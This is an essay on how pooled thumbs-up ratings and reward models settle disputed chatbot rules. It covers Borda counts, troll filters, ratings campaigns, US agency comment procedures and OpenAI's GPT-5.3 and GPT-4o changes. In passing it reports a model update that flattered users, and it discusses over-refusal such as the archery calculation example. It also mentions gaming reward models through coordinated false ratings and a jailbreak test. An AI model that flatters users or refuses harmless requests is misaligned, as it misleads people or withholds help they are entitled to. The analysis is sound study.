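Cancellation has one advantage for people who object, which is that the thumbs-downs continue and somebody at the company may eventually ask why. More pleasant wording and tailored agreement lack this advantage because they make the complaints stop.

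### What Ruth asked for

The outcomes look like this when Ruth and Dennis ask about assisted dying again after training:

| What training does | Answer to Ruth | Answer to Dennis | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule gives way for everyone | The side most raters prefer | The same side | Fall, except among the minority |
| The wording improves | Balanced and warmer | Balanced and warmer | Fall |
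| The model adapts to each user | There is a right to assisted dying | There is no such right | Fall furthest |
| Another reward cancels the ratings | Balanced | Balanced | Continue |

Ruth wanted the model to stop presenting the right to assisted dying and the denial of that right as two reasonable opinions, whoever is asking. She could get that only through what the first row describes, and only if most of the people whose ratings count support assisted dying. If most of them oppose it, her thumbs-down will have helped produce a model that tells everyone the right does not exist.

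Ruth could accept the result if most users agreed with her. Rights campaigners have often welcomed majority support, and few turned down a good law because some legislators had voted for it out of self-interest. But her objection covered every question of rights, and training on approval would settle each of them by what users like to hear. She is bound to be in the minority on some of them, so she would have replaced a rule she considers mistaken with a procedure she has even less reason to accept.

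She claimed that being neutral about rights means taking a side. Someone could accept that claim and rewrite the rule, or reject it and explain why, but none of the four outcomes requires anyone to do either.

Ruth couldn't easily find out which of them had happened, either. If the model affirms the right when she asks again next month, it may have changed its answer for everyone or only for people who sound like her, and she would have to see what it told Dennis to know.

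## Whose objections count when ratings are pooled

Ruth's thumbs-down goes into the reward model's training data along with everyone else's ratings. Its effect depends on how many other people rate similar answers and how often.

### Fifty people in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a developer's rule is that the model should not state doses of prescription medicines and should send users to a doctor or pharmacist instead. Under an alternative rule, the model would give the dose printed in the medicine's leaflet and add a warning. A thousand people try both versions and rate the answers. The difference hardly matters for 950 of them, but the current rule harms the other 50, who manage a long illness at home and often have questions when no pharmacy is open.

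| | Approval under the current rule | Approval under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The 950 | 80% | 75% |
| The 50 | 10% | 80% |
| Pooled, if everyone rates equally often | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| Pooled, if the 50 rate three times as often | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Pooled, if the 50 never rate | 80% | 75% |

The current rule wins if everyone rates equally often and loses if the 50 rate three times as often as the others. The result changes once they rate about 1.4 times as often. Everyone's opinions are the same in every row, and the calculation doesn't include their reasons.

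The majority may be right. Perhaps the current rule prevents some overdoses, and a developer who knew that might keep it even if all 50 complained. But the ratings would look the same whether or not the rule prevented overdoses, because they record only whether people liked the answers.

Training can turn a narrow lead into a large one. Suppose approval is the only reward and the model starts out following each rule half the time. It ends up following the current rule 56% of the time with the drift penalty β at 0.05, and 92% of the time with β at 0.005. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and two groups of raters want different answers. The larger group then gets its answer every time, however small its majority.

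It is hard to predict how often the 50 would rate. Anger might make them rate more, but some people in the eBay study ignored the thumbs buttons when they had a serious complaint. Only users can rate, so if the 50 give up on the model because it won't help them, approval of the current rule rises to 80% simply because they have left. People who never use the chatbot but live with its effects, such as a patient whose carer asks the questions, can't rate it either.

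### What one score does with disagreement

A classifier trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns roughly the averages in the table. The result is less obvious when raters compare two answers instead, as many do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who they are. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers save a little reading time, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford to go. The comparisons record which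 answer each person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when people differ in this way, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a voting method. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each other answer, averaged over those other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score.

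Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the question about assisted dying. Fifty-five rank them as Carol does, with the answer that affirms the right first, the neutral answer second and the answer that denies the right last. The other 45 rank the neutral answer first and the affirming answer last.

| Answer | Preferred to affirming | Preferred to neutral | Preferred to denying | Borda count |
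|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the right | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Neutral | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Denying the right | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model scores the neutral answer highest, although most people prefer the affirming one, so pooling doesn't always favour the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with deep support. It also mentions the classic complaint that the method rewards blandness.

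If the denying answer is left out of the comparisons, the affirming answer beats the neutral one by 55 to 45, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. This matters because a language model usually writes the answers that people compare, and it may write some kinds of answer far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues point out that including several paraphrases of one answer can also change the scores.

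They add that many developers replace the percentages with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, and the affirming answer wins both of its own. Ratings from the same 100 people can therefore produce a neutral model or a partisan one, depending on how an engineer prepares the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no training method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer would do people the most good on average. They warn that simply favouring whoever feels most strongly could be quite dangerous. If people's differences are just random noise that affects every answer equally, the Borda count usually gives the same ranking as the average benefit. Pooling is probably fine for many complaints about wrong dates and broken code.

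### How this differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains why rating an answer is only loosely comparable to voting. Voters in an election choose among the same few candidates, but each rater sees only a tiny part of an unlimited set of possible answers, and nothing guarantees that the people with the most at stake see the answers that concern them. An election also ends with a winner, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated. The 50 patients' ratings might therefore change how the model talks about vitamins or a sick dog, topics the patients never meant to influence.

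Voters also know that they are voting, whereas someone who presses thumbs-down because an answer was unhelpful may not know that the rating counts for or against a rule.

Some results about voting still apply. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always meet four modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking places it higher; the order of two options does not depend on what people think of a third; the group ranking is consistent; and no single person dictates it. The Borda count fails the condition about a third option, which is why removing the denying answer reversed the order of the other two.

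Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no uniquely right voting rule for training a model democratically, and recommends that developers publish the rule they use. That would help Ruth a little, because she could see whether the developer had trained on averages or majority verdicts. Dai and Fleisig warn against taking such theorems as proof that public input is unworkable, because which conditions matter depends on the decision. They are right, but somebody still has to decide which conditions matter for a rule about medicines. A developer who simply uses the standard training method has made that choice without discussing it.

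### Answers that several people would accept

When people have to pick one answer, the data also don't show whether they would have accepted another. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, where people can reasonably give different answers to the same question. Some might date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

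Twenty participants read prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt came with three AI answers, and participants could accept as many as they liked, giving a short reason for each verdict. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, for a total of 321 "preference events" (one person's verdicts on one prompt). In 70% of these events, the person accepted more than one answer. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more judges, so a method that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded at least one answer that most judges accepted.

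The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, which would give the runner-up a slightly lower score rather than discard it, although strong optimization could then make that answer rare.

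The written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted practical advice about office norms. Two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business communication, and their reason was sensible. Thumbs ratings have an advantage over forced choices here because a user can approve of one answer without rejecting another.

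### Dropping people who disagree too often

People sometimes submit ratings in bad faith to corrupt a model, so a developer who trains on public feedback needs a way to filter it. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, describe the filter Meta used for BlenderBot 3x, an update of its research chatbot BlenderBot 3. Adults in the United States had talked to BlenderBot 3 on a public website. About 30% of them were abusive or tried to provoke it, and 31% gave feedback.

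The team split the ratings into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and used it to predict the ratings in the remaining part. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every rating. If a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions too often, the team removed all of that user's ratings from the training data.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They reasoned that one odd rating might be a mistake, but trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so a person's whole record is more informative than any single rating. They tested the method on messages that users had to label safe or unsafe. When half the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, a classifier trained on all the labels misclassified 31% of messages. Removing suspicious users reduced this to 23%, and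 also removing suspicious labels from the remaining users reduced it to 12%. For BlenderBot 3x, removing suspicious users raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

The filter makes mistakes even when nobody is trolling. In a test where every user labelled every message correctly, removing users raised the error rate from 4% to 6% because it discarded good data. Each message in that test had a correct label, but on questions where people disagree about the right answer, the filter cannot distinguish trolls from sincere dissenters.

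In the earlier example of the 50 patients, the classifier predicts a thumbs-up for answers under the current rule because most people give one, but the patients give a thumbs-down nine times out of ten. If they mostly rate answers about medicines under that rule, a filter that removes anyone who disagrees with the classifier more than half the time will remove nearly all of them, and the current rule will win by 80% to 75%. Rating three times as often would not prevent this, and would give the filter more evidence against them. The filter treats their consistent objection the same way as trolling.

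The reported gain in accuracy is little help in assessing this danger, because Xu and colleagues measured it on messages that three paid annotators had all judged the same way. That excludes the contested cases where a dissenter might be right. The annotators also rated as good 70.5% of the messages that users had disliked for "other" reasons, compared with 38.4% of those that users had called off topic. So people whose complaints did not fit the form's categories were more likely to look mistaken. Some users had typed comments that might have explained their ratings, but the team did not use them.

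A developer could reduce the risk by checking what a user disagrees about before deleting their feedback. A troll may disagree with other users about everything, while the 50 patients presumably agree with them about wrong dates and broken code. If a user's disagreements are all about one rule, a person should read that user's comments. BlenderBot 3x was a research project, so it shows what such a filter can do, not what companies do now.

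### Alternatives to a single average

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve disagreement when ratings are pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They trained it on comparisons from people who had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labelling which criterion each person had used. The measured influence of hidden context (here, the unlabelled criterion) rose sharply when they mixed the two sets of comparisons, so the measure had detected the conflict between them.

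They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of the new model. That version was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions.

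With this method, the developer could learn that people disagree sharply about refusals to state doses, and someone could then find out why. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend looking closely at such cases, and this is probably the method's best use for policy review. If a developer instead trained automatically on the bottom of the range, a small group that strongly disliked an answer could almost veto it, whether they were patients who needed a dose or people who wanted help with a crime.

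Kim and colleagues instead make the model's behaviour roughly reflect how many people want each answer. Their method estimates the possible sizes of groups with different preferences from raters' comparisons, so raters need not say which group they belong to. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. They tested the method on recommendations, where it is attractive because variety is welcome.

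Proportionality works less well for a rule. If only the 50 patients wanted the model to state doses, a perfectly proportional model would state them about 5% of the time, regardless of who asked. The patients would still get a refusal 95% of the time. If the rule does prevent overdoses, that protection would be missing at random in the other 5% of cases.

Personalisation looks more promising for the patients. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a person with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that many wishes are conditional. For example, people may want a behaviour on request but not by default, and a single reward is unlikely to preserve that distinction. A personalised model could state doses to the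 50 without changing everyone else's answers.

Learning what people want is harder when few others share their preferences. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalised reward models, looks for such people by measuring how often other users agree with each user's choices. In one of its tests, the 15% of users with the least agreement count as the minority. Meta's filter used a similar statistic to remove people who disagreed with the rest, whereas *PAFO* identifies them so that the model can serve them better. Neither measure shows whether a rule has harmed anyone, since people can have unusual tastes without suffering for them.

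Even a perfectly personalised model needs some common rules. The developer might let the patients opt out of the dose rule if it exists only to protect the person asking. But if it also exists because some people ask about doses to poison somebody, the developer can't use each user's ratings to determine whether the rule applies to them. Personalisation also wouldn't satisfy Ruth, whose objection is about what the model should tell everyone.

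Mishra nevertheless recommends models for particular groups, relying on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that a procedure cannot always give two or more people the final say over their own private matters and also respect every unanimous preference. Mishra infers that one model trained democratically for everybody will always violate some people's private preferences. That may be a good reason to let people choose their chatbot's tone, but Ruth's claim is not about a private matter. A model built for a narrower group would also still need a rule for settling disagreements among its members.

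### Rating together on purpose

Since the result depends on who rates and how often, the 50 patients could organise. Researchers call people's power to influence a company through the data they supply or withhold "data leverage". *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a mathematical model of such campaigns, which Moritz Hardt and others had proposed. The company trains on a mixture:

training data = α × (the group's data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

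α is the group's share of the ratings. If everyone rates equally often, the 50 patients supply 5%, but the alternative rule wins only if they supply more than 1/15, or about 6.7%.

Experiments on music recommendations suggest that small groups can influence what a model recommends. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that inserting one song into randomly chosen playlists made a large recommendation model suggest that song more often and hardly changed other users' recommendations. The researchers altered the training data themselves and left organising real participants to future work.

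A campaign about a common rule would affect other people more. If the patients win, the other 950 get the alternative too, and their approval falls from 80% to 75%. That drop may be justified, but an equally determined group with a bad reason could cause the same drop, and the calculation would be the same for both groups.

Organising is also difficult. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) reviews the long-standing problem of free-riding, in which people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) warns that two groups with different aims can interact in unexpected ways. If supporters of assisted dying began a ratings campaign, opponents could start their own, and the outcome might depend on which side was better organised. The feedback form takes ratings from one person at a time, so it doesn't help either side organise.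 A filter like Meta's might also remove both sides' ratings.

Withholding ratings would be worse for the patients. A data strike can pressure a company if enough people join to make its product worse, but if only the 50 stop rating, the current rule's lead grows from about one percentage point to five.

People can also gain by giving false ratings. In the comparison of three answers about assisted dying, the 55 people like Carol could pretend to prefer the denying answer to the neutral one. The neutral answer's Borda count would then fall from 72.5% to 45%, and the affirming answer would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this incentive a weakness of training on feedback. Dai and Fleisig think it is less pressing than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and each gets a score, rather than one being chosen as the winner. They are probably right about one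 person acting alone, who cannot know which answers a developer will compare. But an organised group could use a simpler tactic, such as marking down every neutral answer its members see.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X that used #keep4o, the hashtag of a user campaign to keep GPT-4o, between August 2025 and March 2026. Users described how they used the model, why its replacement was not good enough for them, and what they wanted OpenAI to do. A search for a campaign's hashtag mostly finds its supporters, so the posts do not show how many users agreed.

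After restoring GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. The campaigners failed to keep the model in ChatGPT, but OpenAI had been able to respond to some of their reasons, which it could not have learned by counting thumbs-down ratings.

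## Whether pooled feedback empowers users or dissolves their voice

People who wanted to keep GPT-4o posted about it tens of thousands of times, often with reasons, but OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it released a less preachy version of ChatGPT and told users that it had heard them. Many of those users had probably only complained or pressed a feedback button. Anyone who wants the public to have some power over AI models could reasonably conclude that pressing feedback buttons is more effective than giving reasons.

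### The case for the button

Writing an objection takes time, confidence and some idea of whom to send it to. Rating an answer requires none of these, which is probably why far more of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Cooper and Zafiroglu had rated answers than had written comments. Of the 50 patients who need to know their doses, perhaps two could write a persuasive critique of the rule that stops the model from stating them. The other 48 can still mark the answers down, and their ratings count the same as professional writers' ratings. People can also be right that a rule is bad without being able to explain why.

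Ratings can also change a model quickly. Han and colleagues needed only a day or two to train each version of Meta's chatbot on users' heart reactions, whereas people from many departments at OpenAI have to agree on the wording of a written rule. When a rating has this effect, the user gets a different answer, which most people would prefer to a letter from the company.

When users gain influence over a model, researchers and the annotators they choose (the people paid to judge answers) lose some. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recounts how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Ratings from the public look democratic by comparison. Han and colleagues defend their own method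 on similar grounds, arguing that developers should learn from users themselves because expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their judgements may not match what everyday users care about.

Sam Altman defended the same idea at the TED conference in April 2025, after his interviewer, Chris Anderson, proposed a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits for AI. Altman replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that he was much more interested in "what our hundreds of millions of users want as a whole". He said AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn their collective preferences, so a few people in a room would no longer have to decide. His example was OpenAI's image generator. The people who set its limits had misjudged what the public wanted, and OpenAI loosened the limits because it could not point to any real-world harm.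 When Anderson objected that the actions of hundreds of millions of people often have unintended consequences, Altman suggested that the same is true of a hundred people in a room.

Altman has a point, because the realistic alternative to users' ratings is usually a small team of employees and contractors. But the method he described is a conversation. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported his thought experiment of an AI that talks to each person for a couple of hours about their values, and at TED he added that an AI could ask people to consider how their wishes would affect others. Ruth could explain her objection to neutrality in a conversation like that. A thumbs-down contains much less information, and about two weeks after the TED talk OpenAI released the update that flattered people, which it had trained partly on thumbs ratings.

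### Between leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how unhappy customers influence an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change what they dislike, which he called voice. Exit is impersonal because a shopper who switches brands gives no explanation, and the manufacturer sees only that sales have fallen. Voice requires people to express their criticism, which can range from faint grumbling to violent protest.

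A thumbs-down combines voice and exit. The user stays and sends the company a signal, as with voice, but the signal is private and wordless, like exit, and the company can respond to the total without knowing anyone's reason.

Hirschman did not think exit was inferior to voice, since competition depends on it and a company can ignore letters for longer than it can ignore lost revenue. But he worried about who leaves. Nigeria's railways served their customers badly despite competition from lorries, and he suggested that the competition had made the service worse, because the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to lorries and the railways could survive without their money. The same could happen if the 50 patients give up on the model, because the people best able to explain the dose rule's harm would be gone.

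He also suspected that people get worse at voice when exit is easy. A feedback button might have a similar effect if people who would have written a complaint feel that they have already made one by pressing it. The gap between the number of people who rate answers and the number who write comments is equally consistent with this and with the more hopeful idea that most people who press the button would otherwise have kept quiet. A company could find out by removing the button for some users and counting their written complaints.

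### Managing people and listening to them

Even if training makes the model affirm the right to assisted dying, Ruth may still feel slighted. A distinction by the philosopher P. F. Strawson helps to explain why. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he contrasted two attitudes people take towards each other. In ordinary dealings, they argue, take offence and feel grateful. When they take what he called the objective attitude, they see another person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought that if you took a wholly objective attitude towards someone, you could talk and even negotiate with them, but not reason with them.

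A company that trains on Ruth's thumbs-down takes something like this attitude. It treats her displeasure as a fact about her to predict and reduce, without asking whether she is right. The comparison is partly unfair, because training changes the model and leaves Ruth alone. It fits better if the model learns to give her the same neutral answer so warmly that she stops objecting, because the developer is then using the model to manage her.

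Strawson did not condemn the objective attitude, which he thought people could take towards anyone for a time, for example when making policy. A hospital that wants shorter queues has to look at its patients partly as numbers, and OpenAI could hardly improve a product for hundreds of millions of people without doing the same to its users. But patients can fairly complain if the hospital collects the numbers and nobody there will talk to them.

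The political theorist Mary Scudder describes what listening to them would involve. In *Beyond Empathy and Inclusion* (2020), a book about democratic debate, she argues that giving everyone a chance to speak is not enough. What people say must also receive uptake, meaning that others consider it fairly. Uptake does not require agreement, so a developer could consider Ruth's argument fairly and still reject it.

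If Scudder is right, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether anyone listened. Ruth receives uptake when the people who wrote the neutrality rule consider her argument, even if they keep the rule. If training on ratings gradually removes the rule instead, she gets the change she wanted without uptake. Companies like to cite changed behaviour as proof that they listened to users, but on this account it doesn't prove that.

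Scudder is also wary of empathy as a substitute for listening, because people who imagine how others see things may guess wrong and feel no need to ask. Reward models can tempt developers to make a similar substitution. Han and colleagues suggest that a company could use predicted hearts to block any new version that users would like less. This is cheaper than asking users, and developers have less reason to ask as the predictions improve.

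Her theory concerns citizens who have to live under the laws they debate, while a user who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it. A company might therefore argue that it owes people a good product and that uptake is the responsibility of parliaments.

### Why American agencies answer comments instead of counting them

US federal agencies handle large numbers of objections without tallying them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, let anyone send written comments, consider them, and explain the final rule. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court described these as comments that, if true, would be relevant to the decision and, if accepted, would require a change in the proposal.

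The number of people who make a point is not part of this test. An agency can reject a view that a million people support if it addresses their arguments, and one good comment can be enough to stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution plan on hold because, in the majority's view, the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to properly answer a concern from the comments about what would happen if some states dropped out.

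Answering arguments also gives cheats less to gain. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. In a vote, the fakes could have decided the matter. A copied comment adds nothing to the argument it copies, however, so an agency that looks for arguments can largely disregard the copies. (It can disregard a million sincere people who send the same letter for the same reason, which they may find hard to accept.)

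One practical advantage of the approach is that a chatbot company would need to answer each argument only once. If 300,000 people press thumbs-down under neutral answers, they may have only a dozen different arguments among them, though finding those arguments would be difficult.

Still, the button avoids some of the system's failings. An agency can take years to finish a rule, and the people who comment are rarely typical of the public. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business interests sent most of the comments on the rules they studied, and that agencies tended to change the rules as business wanted. Ruth might do well under such a system, but the 50 patients would probably need somebody to write for them.

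### What role a rater plays

Companies can have quite different ideas about the role of people who judge AI answers. Coyne distinguishes three roles for paid annotators, and each implies different ways of choosing them and handling their disagreements. Extending these roles to ordinary users is a further inference, but it helps show what a company could mean when it says it follows feedback.

In the first role, *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. If an annotator disagrees with the designers, the annotator is mistaken and the designers can overrule them. User ratings fit this role badly, because nobody has asked users to apply the company's guidelines and most have never read them. In this role, Ruth's thumbs-down counts only as an error, and it would be right to remove her with a filter for people who disagree too often, like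 the one Meta used for BlenderBot 3x.

In the second, *evidence*, annotators know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as that an answer is false, or what the community believes or prefers. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence, but the decision remains theirs. This is the natural way to understand most thumbs ratings. A user who marks down a wrong date supplies evidence about a fact, and thousands of ratings supply evidence about taste, although the raters are not a representative sample.

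Ruth's comment could also count as evidence if the designers treat it as testimony about whether neutrality is fair. The case for counting the 50 patients' feedback is even stronger, since Coyne notes that people in a situation can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss. But in both cases the feedback has to be in words, because a bare thumbs-down shows only that the user was displeased. The quality of Ruth's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone else was displeased.

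In the third role, *authority*, annotators are entitled to settle a question because of who they are, and the designers should follow their decision even if they think it mistaken. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". He suggests that the group must be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the designers must consent to its authority. Thumbs ratings meet neither condition, because users decide for themselves whether to rate and no company has agreed to be bound by the totals. Even in a properly chosen group, Ruth would have only one vote, and she could be outvoted without being told why.

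Coyne thinks designers can mostly settle the model's tone themselves, because the product is theirs, while evidence should settle whether a dose is correct. On political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, he thinks designers should seek binding input from the community. The invented neutrality rule resembles the election question, so by his reasoning neither a team of employees nor a pool of ratings should decide it. Ruth might not welcome this either, since she thinks a right does not depend on what a representative panel says.

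Ruth is most like someone who comments on a federal agency's proposal. She has a reason, and she wants the people who decide to address it. None of the roles describes this, since she is not trying to imitate the designers, claiming to represent the public, or asking for the power to decide. Evidence comes closest, because what she says matters more than who she is, but designers can use evidence without replying to the person who gave it, and Ruth wants a reply.

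Coyne also warns of what he calls misattribution, in which a company's public account of its training does not match how the training works. If the company implies that annotators decided something its own staff controlled, the blame for any harm can seem to shift away from the staff. He suggests calling this "responsibility laundering". Pooled feedback makes it easy, even by accident. Engineers choose which reactions to count and how much weight to give them, and the company can then describe the result as what users wanted. Altman's remarks at TED raise this worry, but it would be unfair to call them laundering. He was mostly describing a hope, and he said that OpenAI had made the change to the image limits and that he was proud of it.

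### Whether being heard makes a loss easier to accept

Companies would have a selfish reason to hear people out if being heard made people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. Psychologists have long found some evidence that it does. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

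In a series of experiments for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues confirmed that fair procedures make people more willing to accept a decision, but found that getting what they wanted mattered far more.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied only people who were told they had lost a vote. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's acceptance of a decision that went against them. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. They always told participants on screen that the opposite side had won.

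About half of the participants had already spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of where other people stood and were guided through three of those people's stories, with recordings of their voices. The experiment could therefore compare the effect of speaking with the effect of learning about others.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart and stories raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, which are large effects for an experiment of this kind. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but the evidence for that was weaker. Being interviewed made people feel more heard by 0.51 standard deviations but had no significant effect on most other measures.

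The two treatments also worked badly together, since the chart's effect on trust was only about 0.18 for people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and took the loss harder. The study was small, so the estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, letting Ruth explain herself at length and then ruling against her could leave her less trusting than other users would be in her place.

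One participant objected afterwards that the only explanation for a decision was that most people supported it, and added, "That's not a reason". Another admitted that if the vote had gone their way, they would have assumed that somebody had listened.

The experiment also shows how easily a process can earn undeserved trust. The researchers chose profiles that leaned against the participant to match each announced result. The recordings were genuine but the majority was staged, and people trusted the decision more after seeing that majority. The researchers needed this design to study people on the losing side. A company could use the same technique to make people feel heard when nobody had considered what they said, so users' satisfaction with a feedback process is poor evidence that their feedback receives uptake.

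### "We heard your feedback loud and clear"

OpenAI's update of 3 March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant, is a strong example for defenders of feedback. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026) describes the complaints that preceded it. Users on Reddit said that ChatGPT made them feel "infantilized" because it assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. One said that telling people to calm down has never calmed anybody. Some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI replied on X that it had heard the complaints "loud and clear" and that the new version "reduces the cringe".

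Strawson's distinction helps explain the annoyance. These users had asked a question and got a reply meant to manage their feelings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The previous version first assured the person that they were not broken. The new one went straight to the answer, a change that needs no published justification.

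It is less clear that pooled ratings deserve the credit. OpenAI also had written complaints and cancelled subscriptions to consider, which are ordinary forms of voice and exit, and it has not explained how much each contributed.

The update also reduced refusals, and the missing explanation matters more for this change. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The old version offered to teach the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. The new version asked for the bow's draw weight and the distance to the target, and offered to calculate the launch angle. OpenAI describes the difference as removing a lengthy preamble, but the old version had also limited its help.

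The old version may have misapplied a rule about weapons to a harmless hobby, or OpenAI may have decided that the rule itself was too strict. The reference to "unnecessary refusals" suggests the first, and OpenAI may well be right about archery. But users who thought the old limit was sensible have no stated decision to dispute, and those who argued against it cannot tell whether they persuaded anyone.

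OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new version did worse than the previous one on tests involving self-harm and disallowed sexual content. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, and it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI does not connect the worse scores with the feedback, and they may have another cause.

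Even so, the scores suggest a weakness in relying on complaints. People annoyed by caution know it and can say so. Someone in distress who was helped by a careful answer is unlikely to post on Reddit to praise the model's caution. Anyone reviewing the reasons for the caution would have to consider both groups, even if only one had complained.

### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This was a product decision, and the campaigners against it were not objecting to a behaviour rule. It is still a useful test because OpenAI justified the decision both by answering users' arguments and by counting users.

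The first reason was that newer models now offered what paying subscribers had wanted when they got GPT-4o restored in August 2025: a model for creative work, with GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. It identified people's main reasons for keeping the model and explained why it thought they no longer applied, which is quite close to what an American agency does with significant comments. Some users disagreed, including one quoted in Mint who said no other model had ever let them think and create on the same level, but these users could at least see which claim they were disputing.

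The second reason was that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. Keeping an old model running costs money, and a company can reasonably focus on the models that most people use. But the percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% is 100,000 people. Mint points out that free users had lost access to GPT-4o the previous August. Most people therefore could not have chosen it, and OpenAI does not explain whether it counted them. If it did, and if one user in twenty pays (an invented figure), 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day, even though a newer model was the default.

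The share also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those people. One user on Reddit credited it with renewing their will to live. Another wrote, "OpenAI calls it '0.1% usage'. We call it betrayal". Companies can choose to take small percentages seriously. Meta's researchers, for example, trained a chatbot on heart reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of its messages.

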